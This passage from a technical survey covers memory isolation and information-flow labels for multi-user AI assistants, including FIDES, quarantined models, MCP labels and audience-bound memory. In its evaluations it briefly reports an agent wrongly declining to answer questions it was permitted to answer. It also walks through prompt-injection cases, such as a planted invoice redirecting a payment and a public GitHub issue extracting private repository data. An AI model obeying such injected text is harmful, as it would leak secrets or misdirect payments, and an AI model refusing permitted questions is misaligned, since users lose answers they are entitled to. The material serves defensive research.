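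In Claude Tag, Anthropic lets information flow from public channels into private ones but not back. This works well for protecting secrets but less well for containing falsehoods, because a mistaken or planted note from any public channel can reach every private one. In July, Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explained that when a private channel became public, new sessions stopped reading the notes saved while it was private. Under the December rules, the notes stay with the channel and Claude keeps reading them. Anyone in a channel can ask to see its notes, so making a private channel public now also gives whoever joins access to its earlier notes.

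Access to tools also depends on the channel. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) acknowledges that a member who can't open a code repository could still ask Claude to read it if an administrator has given the channel's agent access. Administrators can avoid this by giving the agent no more access than the least-privileged member has. Anthropic plans an optional check that the requester has permission too, which would resemble the two conditions in Collaborative Memory.

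Group chats need a memory boundary because their members may have nothing else in common. When OpenAI launched group chats in ChatGPT, it kept personal memory out and saved no new memories from them, according to the announcement that Gruber (2025) quotes. OpenAI is now retiring the feature, and its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says nobody could start or join one after July 9, 2026. In Teams group chats, Microsoft's Copilot automatically shows everyone an answer if it drew on the web or on sources that all members can open. If an answer may draw on personal memory, Copilot shows the requester a preview and waits for approval. Private memory enters the context in this design, so the protection depends on the requester noticing what the answer reveals.

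### Counting the stores

All these products use coarse compartments, partly because the number of possible reader sets grows exponentially with the number of people. Each person is either in a set or out of it, so *n* people can form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. Ana, Ben and Chloe can form seven: three with one person, three with two, and one with everybody. Ten people can form 1,023, and each person belongs to 512 of them. If every set had its own store, answering one person's question might require searching 512 stores.

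In practice, a company would create a store only when a memory needed it. The four memories in the running example use three of the seven reader sets. But combining memories produces new sets. Ben's briefing combines m1 and m2, so only he may read it, and it needs a fourth store.

The usual compromise is to give each person a private store and have everyone share one common store. The repair procedure, m3, goes into the common store. The other three memories each have two readers, so a private store is too restrictive for them and the common store is too open.

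| Where the two-reader memories go | Copies stored | Memories exposed to the wrong person | Memories hidden from an entitled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common store | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| One reader's private store | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Both readers' private stores | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If a shared fact is copied into each store that needs it, someone has to find and correct every copy when the fact changes. Copying also doesn't help when Ben and Chloe talk to the assistant together, because opening Ben's store would expose the pay review to Chloe.

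### What joins two compartments

Two memory stores stay separate only while nothing reads from one and writes to the other. In Zupper's repaired system, the finance agent has no access to the pool of health information, and when Echo tested a health query from it, the search returned nothing. But the main assistant may read the health pool and write to a general pool called "context", which the finance agent reads. If the main assistant mentions a diagnosis in a general note, the finance agent can receive it without anyone breaking a rule in the access table. Echo reports no such leak, but admits that nobody could trace bad information through the shared pools after the fact.

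A coordinator can pass information between compartments without accessing a memory store. In Collaborative Memory, a coordinator model divides each job among the agents. In an example about selling skincare in Europe, the market agent picks out seven countries. The coordinator then asks the finance agent about Germany and the other markets identified, and the finance agent's reply names all seven. If the software records only the finance agent as the reply's source, a user who isn't allowed to call the market agent can later read that agent's findings in the reply.

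Shared files and summaries have the same effect. Two agents in separate compartments may both be allowed to edit a team spreadsheet, where each can read what the other writes. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary file permissions are little help, because the operating system can check whether an agent is allowed to change a file but not whether the new text came from a poisoned memory. The writing rule in the Chinese Wall model does prevent this, but it also stops an agent that has read two clients' files from saving anything.

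### Why builders still use walls

Despite these failures, sealed memory stores have advantages that are hard to match with finer controls. They need only a small trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. These are mainly the login, the code that chooses the store, and whatever keeps running instances apart. Even if the model misreads an instruction or obeys an injected one, it can't reveal a memory from a store that the software never opened.

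An auditor can also check the separation between memory stores without interpreting what's in them. The auditor lists the stores, who can open each one, and which agents can open more than one. That last list would have revealed the route through Zupper's main assistant.

Separate stores also contain information when the records inside them are bad. If a memory system merges two of Ben's remarks and loses track of where each came from, the result is still in Ben's store, where only Ben's agent can retrieve it. A false memory is confined in the same way. Someone has to put each conversation in the right store, but that is one visible decision for a whole project, while labeling every memory requires many small ones.

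Separate stores may also sacrifice little of the benefit of shared memory, since most of the benefit in the ShareMem experiments came from users' own past work. They work well for a law firm's rival clients, who rarely have a legitimate reason to share anything, but much less well for Ana, Ben and Chloe, because three of their four memories belong to overlapping pairs of people.

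## Labels that follow information through a running agent

Separate stores work badly for overlapping groups because someone has to choose a store for each memory before anyone knows what the assistant will combine it with. Information-flow control postpones that decision. The software lets m1 and m2 enter the same computation, labels the result with who may see it, and checks that label before the result goes anywhere.

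Most of the theory was developed decades ago for ordinary programs. It applies to agents with little change, except at the step where a language model turns its context into an answer. Most of the recent research focuses on that step.

### How two labels combine

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) derives the structure that any consistent set of labels must have. The model has a set of security classes, a relation A → B meaning that information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator that gives the class of anything a program computes from two inputs. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must also hold, or a program could get around a ban on A → C by copying the data through B. Both inputs must be allowed to flow into the result's class, since otherwise the computation itself would break the flow rules. The result's class must also be the least restrictive such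 class, because a destination that may receive each input separately may also receive something computed from both. If there are finitely many classes, including a lowest one, these conditions make them a lattice, so the classes are partially ordered and any two have a least upper bound.

When a label consists of a reader set R and a trust level t, information may flow from (R1, t1) to (R2, t2) if R2 ⊆ R1 and t2 ≤ t1, counting untrusted as lower than trusted. The combination rule is then

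(R1, t1) ⊔ (R2, t2) = (R1 ∩ R2, min(t1, t2))

Anyone who reads the result must be entitled to read both sources, and the intersection is the largest group of whom that is true. The result is also no more trusted than its least trusted source. For a summary of all four memories in the running example, this gives

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ben}

min(trusted, trusted, untrusted, untrusted) = untrusted

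Only Ben may read that summary, and the assistant must not use it to decide a payment. Information drawn from fewer memories can sometimes be shared more widely. Ben's estimate of when the repair will be finished draws only on m2 and m3, so its label is ({Ben, Chloe}, untrusted), and he can share it with Chloe. No administrator had to foresee that combination or create a store for it.

### Secrecy and integrity as flow rules

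The best-known rule for secrecy is the Bell–LaPadula model, which *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) presents as a way to enforce policies of Denning's kind. Each running program has a clearance. It may read only data that may flow to that clearance, and write only to places that the clearance may flow to. Denning explains that this is enough because, whatever the program does internally, information can pass from a source to a destination only through the clearance, so the labels allow every such flow.

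This suits a language model because nobody has to understand what happens inside the model. If the company starts an agent instance with the clearance {Ben, Chloe}, the instance can read m2 and m3 but not m1 or m4, and anything it writes may go to Ben, Chloe or both. But someone has to choose the clearance before the work begins.

Biba's model reverses the rule to protect integrity. Data may not influence anything that requires more trust than the data has. In Girrens and Wang's version, each tool has a minimum trust level for its inputs, so a payment tool that requires trusted inputs can't take the account number from m4. Each tool also has a maximum confidentiality level for its inputs, which is the Bell–LaPadula part of the check.

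Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what complete success would mean for rules like these. Take any sequence w of commands from all the users of a system. Delete the commands that a group G issued, and call the remaining sequence w − G. The group is noninterfering with a user u if, for every possible w,

output(w, u) = output(w − G, u)

For the company, this means that if someone reran the assistant's whole history without anything Ana told it in confidence, Chloe would see exactly the same output. A policy can be limited to some of a group's commands, so Ana's contributions to shared memories could still reach Chloe. The standard is very strict. In one of the paper's examples, nothing that certain commands do to a file may affect a particular user, so if the file did not exist at the start, the system must keep telling that user it doesn't exist,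 even after someone has created it.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ even with identical inputs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, therefore uses a probabilistic form of noninterference. Its guarantee does not cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

### Keeping each owner's terms separate

A bare reader set has no record of who imposed which restriction. When the assistant combines m1 and m2 into a briefing that only Ben may read, nothing in the set {Ben} shows whom to ask if Chloe needs the briefing too. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, solved this by keeping a separate reader set for each owner of the data. If Ana owns the pay review and Ben owns the outage report, the briefing has the label

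{Ana: Ana, Ben; Ben: Ben, Chloe}

A person may read the briefing only if they are in every owner's set, which again leaves just Ben. But Ana can now add Chloe to her part of the label, and then both Ben and Chloe may read it. Ben can't make that change for her. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result has all the owners of both, and each owner's reader set is the intersection of the sets that owner gave.

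Myers and Liskov designed this for people who don't trust one another or any central authority. In one of their examples, researchers run a statistics package on patients' records. The researchers don't want the package's makers to leak the records, and the makers don't want the researchers to see the package's database. At first, the result carries both sides' restrictions, so only the makers may read it, and the package has to lift its makers' restriction before the researchers can see their results. Agents that work for several companies would face the same problem.

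### Decisions that give secrets away

Copying the pay review into a message is an explicit flow. Suppose Ana instead tells the assistant to invite Chloe to a meeting if the review recommends moving someone to her team. The invitation contains no text from the review, but Chloe can work out the recommendation when it arrives. This is an implicit flow, in which a secret determines whether something happens. If Chloe knows about the arrangement, she also learns something when no invitation comes. Denning illustrates this with a one-line program, "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran.

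The standard remedy, which Denning credits to Fenton, is to give the program's current position a label. When the program enters a branch, the software combines the position's label with the condition's label, and it restores the old label when the program leaves the branch. Everything the program does inside the branch gets the condition's restrictions, so the invitation to Chloe would get the restrictions on the pay review.

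Marking variables as secret only in the branch that runs can still leak a secret. Let z be secret, and let x and y start out false and public. The program sets x to true if z is false, and then sets y to true if x is false. If z is true, the first step does nothing, so x stays false and public, and the second step sets y to true. If z is false, x becomes true and secret, and the second step does nothing. In both cases y ends up equal to z but keeps its public label.

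Girrens and Wang avoid the problem by checking a whole plan before any of it runs. Their planner is a language model that writes a short program in a restricted language. The checker applies each condition's label to both branches of a conditional and to the body of a loop. The planner must write the complete plan before it receives any results. If the checker rejects the plan, the request fails, because letting the planner try again would give it information about what the checker found.

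### Label creep

Each combination can shrink the reader set and lower the trust level, but it can never expand the set or raise the level. Labels therefore tend to become so restrictive that people can hardly share or act on anything, a problem called label creep. Suppose each memory that the assistant retrieves for Ben has an independent 80% chance of being one that Chloe may also read. She may then read 80% of answers based on one memory, but only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of answers based on ten. In the worst case, the assistant combines a memory that only Ana may read with one that only Chloe may read, and nobody may read the result. Myers and Liskov acknowledge in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* that information-flow control has been difficult to put into practice.

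Persistent memory makes label creep worse. A context's label disappears when the session ends, but a saved summary keeps its label, which restricts every later session that retrieves the summary.

Research operating systems ran into the same difficulty with programs that serve many users. Asbestos (2005) raised a process's label automatically when the process received restricted data. A web server that handled one user after another would soon have accumulated every user's restrictions, so Asbestos let a single process hold many small isolated contexts, one for each user, each with its own label. HiStar (2006) saved the whole state of the machine to disk, including labels, so data kept the same restrictions after a restart. It also required programs to request changes to their own labels, because an automatic change can itself reveal that something secret arrived. Flume (2007) brought labels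 to Linux, where each file kept the label it received at creation.

These systems limited label creep by dividing work among many small processes and letting a few trusted programs remove particular restrictions, but they did not eliminate it. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a fresh context for each task, with some trusted way to relax labels.

### A context label for the whole conversation

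A language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so the combination rule has to cover the whole context. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes one early response, a system called f-secure that lets the model read only trusted information while it plans.

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, keeps one label for the entire context. The label starts as trusted and public, and FIDES combines it with the label of each new tool result the model will see. Anything the model then produces, including a tool call, gets the context's label.

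Ordinary software checks that label before each tool call. It can require a trusted context for an action with consequences, such as a payment, and it can require that every recipient of a message be in the reader set. For Ben's message to Chloe about the outage, reading m2 changes the context's readers to Ben and Chloe, and reading m1, which the search also returned, leaves only Ben. When the model calls the tool to send the message, the software blocks the call because Chloe is not in the reader set.

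Once a simple agent with these checks reads one untrusted email, it can't take any further action that requires trust. To avoid this, FIDES keeps some results out of the context. If part of a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, the software stores that part under a variable name and shows the model only the name, so the context's label doesn't change. The model can use the name as an argument in a later tool call, and the software then inserts the stored text with its original label.

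This lets the agent forward an email it has never read. If Ben asks the assistant to send Chloe the repair procedure, m3, the model can ask to send a message with the variable's name as its content. An instruction hidden in m3 can't affect that request, because the model never sees m3.

### The quarantined model

Many tasks require reading the hidden text, if only to summarise it. For this, FIDES uses a quarantined model, a second language model with no tools. The planner sends it a question and some variables, and the software stores the answer in a new variable with the combined label of everything the quarantined model read. A summary of m3 is therefore still untrusted. Costa and colleagues took this design from the programmer Simon Willison, who described it in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. An injected instruction can still spoil the quarantined model's answer, for example by making it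 return an empty summary, but it can't make that model send or buy anything.

Some tasks require the planner to use information from the hidden text before it can proceed. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the task is to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner needs only a yes or no, so it can query the quarantined model for an answer in that form and read it. FIDES records that form in the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text.

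The attacker may still control the answer, but the restriction limits how much the attacker can convey to one bit for a yes or no and log₂ k bits for a choice among k options. The bits add up, since eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 cases. Even a single bit can be enough if it decides whether a payment goes ahead. Accepting the answer is a form of endorsement, and somebody has to decide for each tool whether accepting it is safe.

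### What FIDES guarantees

The formal guarantee for FIDES is explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It rules out direct flows of secret data into places an attacker can observe, but it does not cover what the attacker could infer from which tools the agent chose to call. The invitation to Chloe would leak information through that kind of inference. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after reading a secret. Their formal analysis also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

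They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with GPT-4o as both planner and quarantined model. The table gives the number of successful attacks and, for runs without attacks, the percentage of tasks the agent completed in each of the four simulated settings. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged on inspection not to be real successes. (AgentDojo itself recorded three for FIDES with checks.)

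| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables only, with checks | 0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The zeros are good evidence that the software enforced its policies, but they can't show whether a company would label the right fields before anyone had attacked them. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of its attacks targets, then blocked sensitive actions that depended on those fields.

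With GPT-4o, FIDES with checks completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for the basic agent with checks and 84% for the basic agent without them. Some of the drop from 84% occurred because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, and current ones would presumably do better.

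But better models can't remove the whole loss. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the agent has to read data before it can know which tools to use. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions there, which is also what a prompt injection tries to make it do. FIDES usually blocks such tasks, and Costa and colleagues count those failures as intended.

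The experiment also left out two things that matter for shared memory. Although FIDES can hide confidential data in variables, in the tests it hid only untrusted data and relied on the checks to protect secrets. The tests also didn't restrict the form of the quarantined model's answers. The benchmark therefore shows little about how well an agent could work for Ben while the software kept m1 out of its context.

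The policies in these tests required a trusted context for sensitive actions but did not check whether the arguments were trusted. Under such a policy, the supplier's invoice, m4, would defeat FIDES. The software would hide the account number in a variable, the model would correctly request a payment to that variable, and the thief would get the money. FIDES can check arguments, so the company could require a trusted account number, but then Ana couldn't pay from the invoice.

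Girrens and Wang apply the stricter rule to every tool. On AgentDojo, their system reduced the attack success rate to zero, but turning on label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of AgentDojo with several related requests in each test, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

### Dropping the labels of unused inputs

Costa and colleagues reduce label creep by keeping restricted data out of the context. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, tried to reduce it after the model has read everything. They propose leaving a restricted document's label off an answer if the model would have given much the same answer without that document.

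The software first lets the model answer from the full context. It then considers less restrictive labels one at a time. For each, it calculates how likely the model would have been to produce the original answer from only the documents that the label permits. It measures this with perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word or piece of a word. If perplexity rises by no more than a chosen tolerance λ, the label is acceptable. The software picks an acceptable label, runs the model again on only the permitted documents, and returns the new answer.

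With m1 and m2 in the context, for example, the software can test the label {Ben, Chloe}, which permits only m2. If the model would be about as likely to write the outage message without the pay review, the software discards that message and has the model write another from m2 alone, which Chloe may read.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models. In a synthetic test with 14 documents in each context, it found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of questions, while asking the larger model which documents it had used worked for 13%. On questions about news articles, a less restrictive label was possible in 647 cases, and the method found it in 57% of them with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. In the test closest to an agent's work, it improved 17 and 19 of 20 labels, but the sample is very small. If each document has a different label, the number of extra model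 calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents, but the search is short when there are only two labels, such as trusted and untrusted.

The method needs the second run to be safe. If the software had only relabeled the first answer, a wrong estimate could have let a trace of the pay review through. The model writes the new answer without m1, so a wrong estimate can make that answer worse but can't put the review's text into it.

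The method gives up noninterference, because the software chooses the label after reading all the documents, including the secret ones. Suppose Chloe receives the message if the pay review made no difference and receives nothing if it did. She then learns one bit about the review from whether the message arrives. One request leaks little, at most log₂ k bits for a choice among k labels, but someone who can make many requests might learn more. An attacker can also make the method useless, without learning anything, by adding unreliable text that distracts the model enough to prevent any improvement in the label.

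If it's clear from the start that an answer is for Chloe, the software doesn't need this search. As Siddiqui and colleagues note, it can retrieve only what the intended label permits. Their method is more useful when nobody yet knows who will use the result, as with an email that someone may forward, an answer that the system saves for later, or a new shared memory.

Later researchers have looked for better ways to estimate influence. Costa and colleagues describe RTBAS, a 2025 system that uses either the model's attention weights or another language model's judgement to decide which inputs mattered. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring influence by making small changes to a passage's embeddings and calculating how much the probabilities of the model's possible outputs change. Software could then call for intervention only when the flow from a passage is large enough. But because the measure is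 based on small changes to the existing text, a low value may not show what would have happened if the pay review had said something quite different. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about each input, which would require a company to decide how much of a pay review it is willing to leak.

### Labels in Microsoft's agent software

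Microsoft began adding these methods to real agent software in 2026, as its *Information-flow control* describes. Agents commonly connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for requests and results. Microsoft put the labels in the protocol's existing fields for extra information, so software that doesn't support them can ignore them. A label can apply to a whole result or to one part of it.

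Microsoft worked with GitHub to label what GitHub's MCP server returns. Files and issues from public repositories are labeled public and untrusted, and those from private repositories are labeled private and trusted. This is enough to stop a known attack in which a stranger posts an issue in a public repository asking the agent for information from a private one. An agent that has read both the issue and the private files has an untrusted, private context, so the policy forbids it from posting publicly. The labels are crude, though, since a private repository can easily contain text that an employee copied from a stranger.

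Two Microsoft products use the labels. GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs in a terminal, keeps a single context label and checks it before tool calls. The Python version of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, also offers variables and a quarantined model. When a tool call breaks a policy, the framework blocks it or asks a person, depending on the developer's settings.

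Coverage is still limited. The Copilot CLI feature is experimental and off by default. It has policies only for selected GitHub tools and doesn't support other MCP servers. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to servers that lack them, but for each tool a developer must describe the format of the results, write a function to compute their labels, and write or choose a policy.

The choice of policy can matter as much as the labels. Microsoft's sample policy for sending a message to a Teams channel allows the message if the context is trusted. The software compares the channel's members with the reader set only if the context is untrusted, and it asks the user if a member is not in the set. The policy is based on the reasoning that an attacker can't have caused a disclosure from a trusted context, but the assistant can still cause one by mistake. The pay review and the outage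 report are both trusted, so under this policy the assistant could send Chloe a message based on both without asking Ben. Costa and colleagues' stricter option, which requires both a trusted context and permitted recipients, would prevent that.

A simpler design requires less work from developers but makes fewer distinctions. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway that labels each tool as high or low confidentiality and keeps one label for each session. In its GitHub example, the gateway blocks an agent from reading a private repository after it has read a public issue. This stops the attack, but it would also stop a programmer's agent from reading the private code it needs to fix a publicly reported bug. Someone still has to label every tool by hand, and a single label doesn't suit a tool that can read both public and private repositories.

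A shared memory is a tool of that kind, because one search can return notes with different readers. As a fallback for tools without detailed labels, Microsoft suggests marking everything from a tool that requires a login as private. In the company's memory store, this would give m1, m2, m3 and m4 the same confidentiality label, so the labels would no longer show which of them Chloe may read.

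## Reader permissions on stored, summarised and retrieved memories

Software can enforce reader sets inside a shared store only if every item has one, including items that a model wrote from several others. Liu's audience-bound memory assigns a reader set when the software saves a memory, works out a new one for each summary, and checks reader sets before every call to the model. Liu designed it for a personal agent that talks to other people on its owner's behalf, so the owner belongs to every reader set. In the running example, Ben can stand in for the owner because he may read all four memories.

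### Saving who was present

In Liu's design, a memory's permitted readers are the people who were in the conversation where the agent learned it. Email, team chat and text messages already identify participants by an address, an account or a phone number, and a component called an identity resolver matches each identifier to one person. If Ana and Ben discuss the pay review with the assistant, m1 gets the reader set {Ana, Ben}. The reader set for the invoice, m4, is everyone on the email, including the supplier, who wrote it and so learns nothing from it. The software can also save an item as public, which suits the repair procedure, m3, because anyone can open the web page. If the software can't establish who was present, it does not save the memory.

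The software doesn't use a memory's text to decide who may read it, so an attacker can't add readers by writing that everyone may see it. Liu points out that this protects only confidentiality. A false invoice sent to Ana and Ben stays hidden from everyone else, but it could still deceive them, and they may be the people who pay invoices.

Other systems use a memory's content to decide who may read it. *AIM* (2026) describes a framework that classifies each user's input as private or public. MIXUA, the system in *Who Remembers What?*, decides whether each lesson should be open to one user or all users, and to one agent or all agents. It also splits the record of each task into a protected part and a reusable part, and gives them to separate writers. Anything written from the protected part can enter only that user's own memory. At most 0.02% of the researchers' probes found a planted private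 fact where it was forbidden. But neither system has a category that fits m2, which Ben and Chloe may read but Ana may not.

Privacy instructions are a poor substitute for such safeguards. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, splitting memory into private and shared parts raised the completeness of the agents' work from 58.9% to 65.5%. However, the shared part had a 35.8% rate of violations in which information was visible to the wrong user, and privacy instructions alone did not eliminate these violations.

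Presence is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to who should know something. The reader set includes a contractor who was in the channel by mistake and leaves out a colleague who missed the meeting but needs the information.

### Splitting a summary or restricting it

Suppose the assistant writes a weekly summary from m1 and m2. If the two subjects can be summarised separately, Liu's software makes one summary of the pay review, which Ana and Ben can read, and another of the outage, which Ben and Chloe can read. If the summary has to be a single text, it gets the intersection of the two reader sets, so only Ben can read it.

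Splitting therefore keeps more of the information usable, but some conclusions need both sources and can't be split. For example, only Ben may read a note that the employee under review handled the outage well. If the software lacks a complete record of a summary's sources, it either doesn't create the summary or quarantines it so that no search returns it.

Suppressing every summary with mixed sources would be simpler than restricting each one to the intersection of its sources' permitted readers. Liu compared the two approaches in eight matched cases. The summary remained available in all eight under intersection and in none under suppression, although a search ranked it first in only four. Eight cases are enough to check that intersection works, but too few to estimate how often it helps.

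The software builds the list of sources from the records it gave the model and ignores any source attributions in the model's output. This is safe but can exclude more readers than necessary. Mem0, for example, gives the model ten neighbouring memories when it updates one. Under Liu's rule, the updated memory would get the intersection of all their reader sets, so a careful builder would give the model only neighbours with the same reader set.

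Knowledge graphs make reader permissions harder to determine because they often hold one running description of each customer or person, compiled from many conversations. In the system that Liu's earlier paper examined, these descriptions did not record the source of each statement, so the software showed them only to the owner.

### Which memories enter a conversation

When someone asks a question, the software finds the memories that it may use with this rule:

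Adm(C, t) = { m : Current(m, t), and V(C) ⊆ A for some A in AuthSets(m, t) }

Here C is one turn of a conversation, t is the time, and Adm(C, t) is the set of memories m that the software may admit to the context. V(C) is the set of viewers, meaning everyone present for that turn. Current(m, t) means that m and everything it came from have complete source records and have not been replaced, frozen, quarantined or withdrawn. AuthSets(m, t) contains m's original reader set and any others that someone has deliberately granted since.

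A single authorised set must contain all the viewers. Suppose m1 has an original reader set, {Ana, Ben}, and a later grant to {Ben, Chloe}. The assistant may use m1 with Ana and Ben or with Ben and Chloe, but not with all three together, because neither set contains all three.

Without any grants, the rule gives these results for the four memories, with m3 saved as public:

| People present | Pay review (m1) | Outage (m2) | Repair procedure (m3) | Invoice (m4) |
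|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben and Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ana and Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ben and someone unidentified | No | No | Yes | No |

Adding a person to a conversation can only reduce the set of memories the assistant may use. If the software cannot determine who is present, it treats the conversation as open to everyone and admits only public memories.

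The rule sometimes withholds facts that everyone present knows. If Ben tells Ana and Chloe the same news in separate chats, the store holds one memory readable by {Ana, Ben} and another readable by {Ben, Chloe}, and the assistant can use neither when all three meet. Liu accepts this overblocking because avoiding it would require software to determine from the content whether two memories hold the same fact, and a mistake could leak a secret.

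More seriously, V(C) covers only the people in the conversation, not the people affected by the assistant's later actions. If Ben, alone with the assistant, asks it to email Chloe about the outage, the pay review may enter the context and leak into the email. Liu leaves the authorisation of actions out of scope. The software could count Chloe as a viewer while the model drafts the email, or check the context's label before sending, as FIDES does.

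### Checking readers before ranking

The rule determines which memories are eligible, and the software then chooses the most relevant ones. It could instead rank the whole store, take the top 20 memories, and remove those that the viewers may not see. Either order keeps forbidden text out of the model's context, but filtering last can leave out permitted memories that filtering first would include.

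Suppose the model has room for five memories, and Chloe is allowed to read one in ten of those in the store. If the software retrieves the 20 most relevant memories before checking permissions, and permission is unrelated to relevance, those 20 will include two she is allowed to read, on average. They may include none if personnel and accounts have written a lot about the customer she asks about. The assistant would then tell her that it found nothing, even if the memory she needed ranked 21st. Checking permissions first keeps memories she isn't allowed to read out of the top 20.

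Liu's software checks every candidate before ranking any, which is practical for a small store. On a busy laptop with 134 memories, a typical retrieval took 0.6 seconds with one version and 0.8 with another. Large vector stores avoid examining every item, often by using a graph that links each item to similar ones. A search moves through the graph towards the question and keeps a queue of the best candidates so far, which forbidden items can fill.

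Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measure the problem with an inflation factor:

λ = (items in the index) / (items in the index that the reader may see), rounded up

The search needs a queue λ times as long to find as many permitted items as before. If Chloe may read 5,000 of 100,000 memories, λ is 20, so a search that normally keeps 50 candidates has to keep 1,000.

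A separate index for each reader avoids this waste but stores every shared memory several times. Han and colleagues propose a compromise called VEDA, which first groups items by the exact set of roles that may read them. For the company's store, it would put m1 and m4 in one group, m2 in another and m3 in a third. It then copies some groups and merges others so that searches take as little computation as possible within a storage limit. In tests with one role per query, VEDA was 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as one earlier partitioning method and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as another.

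The grouping would also suit conversations, because the software could search only the groups whose readers include everyone present. For Ben and Chloe, those are the groups holding m2 and m3. But Han and colleagues found that for someone allowed to read most of the store, searching one large index and filtering the results afterwards takes less work.

### The test on 10,000 histories

Liu built two versions of the memory, a flat store and a graph of relationships, and tested both on 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. A program generated the histories, so it was known who had heard each fact. The program also inserted as many as eight distractors, similar facts about other people. Recall was the share of the evidence needed for an answer that appeared among the five memories chosen for the model, counting only evidence that the people present were allowed to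 see.

Liu ran four other retrieval methods on the same histories. The recall figures below are averages over six questions per history, with eight distractors.

| How the software chose memories | Recall | Contexts containing a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
| Check readers, then rank (both of Liu's versions) | 0.972 | 0 of 200,000 |
| Keep a list of readable memories for each person, then rank | 0.972 | 0 of 60,000 |
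| Rank, keep the top 20, then remove forbidden items | 0.972 | 0 of 60,000 |
| Search only the current session's store | 0.740 | 0 of 60,000 |
| Rank everything, with no reader check | 0.674 | 82,266 of 100,000 |

The zeros for Liu's versions follow from the design, because a forbidden item can't enter a context if the code applies the admission rule correctly on every path. The 200,000 clean contexts therefore test for programming mistakes. Liu also made deliberately faulty versions of the code, with defects such as a reversed subset check, and the tests caught 71 of them.

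Recall had to be measured because the rule can make a memory eligible but can't ensure that the ranking finds it. The 82% exposure rate was also measured, but the program deliberately put relevant facts about other people into the histories, so the rate doesn't show how often an ordinary office assistant would retrieve a secret.

The isolated stores missed evidence that people had shared in other sessions. Their recall levelled off at 0.750 even when Liu allowed 20 memories instead of five, whereas the audience-bound stores reached full recall with ten.

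Distractors reduced recall when retrieval had no reader check. On questions about a fact that had changed over time, recall fell from 0.974 with no distractors to 0.616 with eight. Liu's versions stayed at 0.974 because the distractors were forbidden to the reader and so could not displace relevant memories. Access control improved recall in this test only because every forbidden distractor was also irrelevant. When a colleague's secret would help answer the question, withholding it can make the answer worse, and this measure of recall would not reflect that loss.

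Filtering after ranking did exactly as well as filtering before, but the experiment did not test the case in which filtering afterwards fails, because eight distractors were too few to fill the 20 places. The result therefore does not undermine the argument for checking readers first. The experiment did confirm that forbidden items compete with permitted ones if they are not removed.

Liu also predicted that the reader check would reduce answers that gave one person's fact as another's, but the tests did not confirm this. AI judges found 7 such errors in 9,984 answers without a reader check, and none in the 9,965 and 9,966 answers from Liu's two versions with one. The difference was only about 0.07 percentage points, and the statistical test Liu had chosen in advance subtracts at least 0.17 points to allow for chance. There were so few errors without the check that even eliminating all of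 them could not have confirmed the prediction. These errors were rare even though most of the unchecked contexts contained forbidden facts, so looking only for them would have made unchecked retrieval seem almost harmless.

There is less evidence from outside the synthetic histories. On three existing memory benchmarks, all six methods had the same recall, but those benchmarks contain no competing facts from conversations the reader was not part of. *GateMem* includes many people with different permissions, but none of its 2,218 questions has the reader labels that Liu needed. Liu also added the rule to an existing personal agent and ran 42 scenarios with five answers each. An AI reviewer judged 195 of the 210 answers correct. In the other 15, the agent wrongly declined to answer, sometimes even though the rule allowed it to use the evidence.

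### How the guarantee can fail

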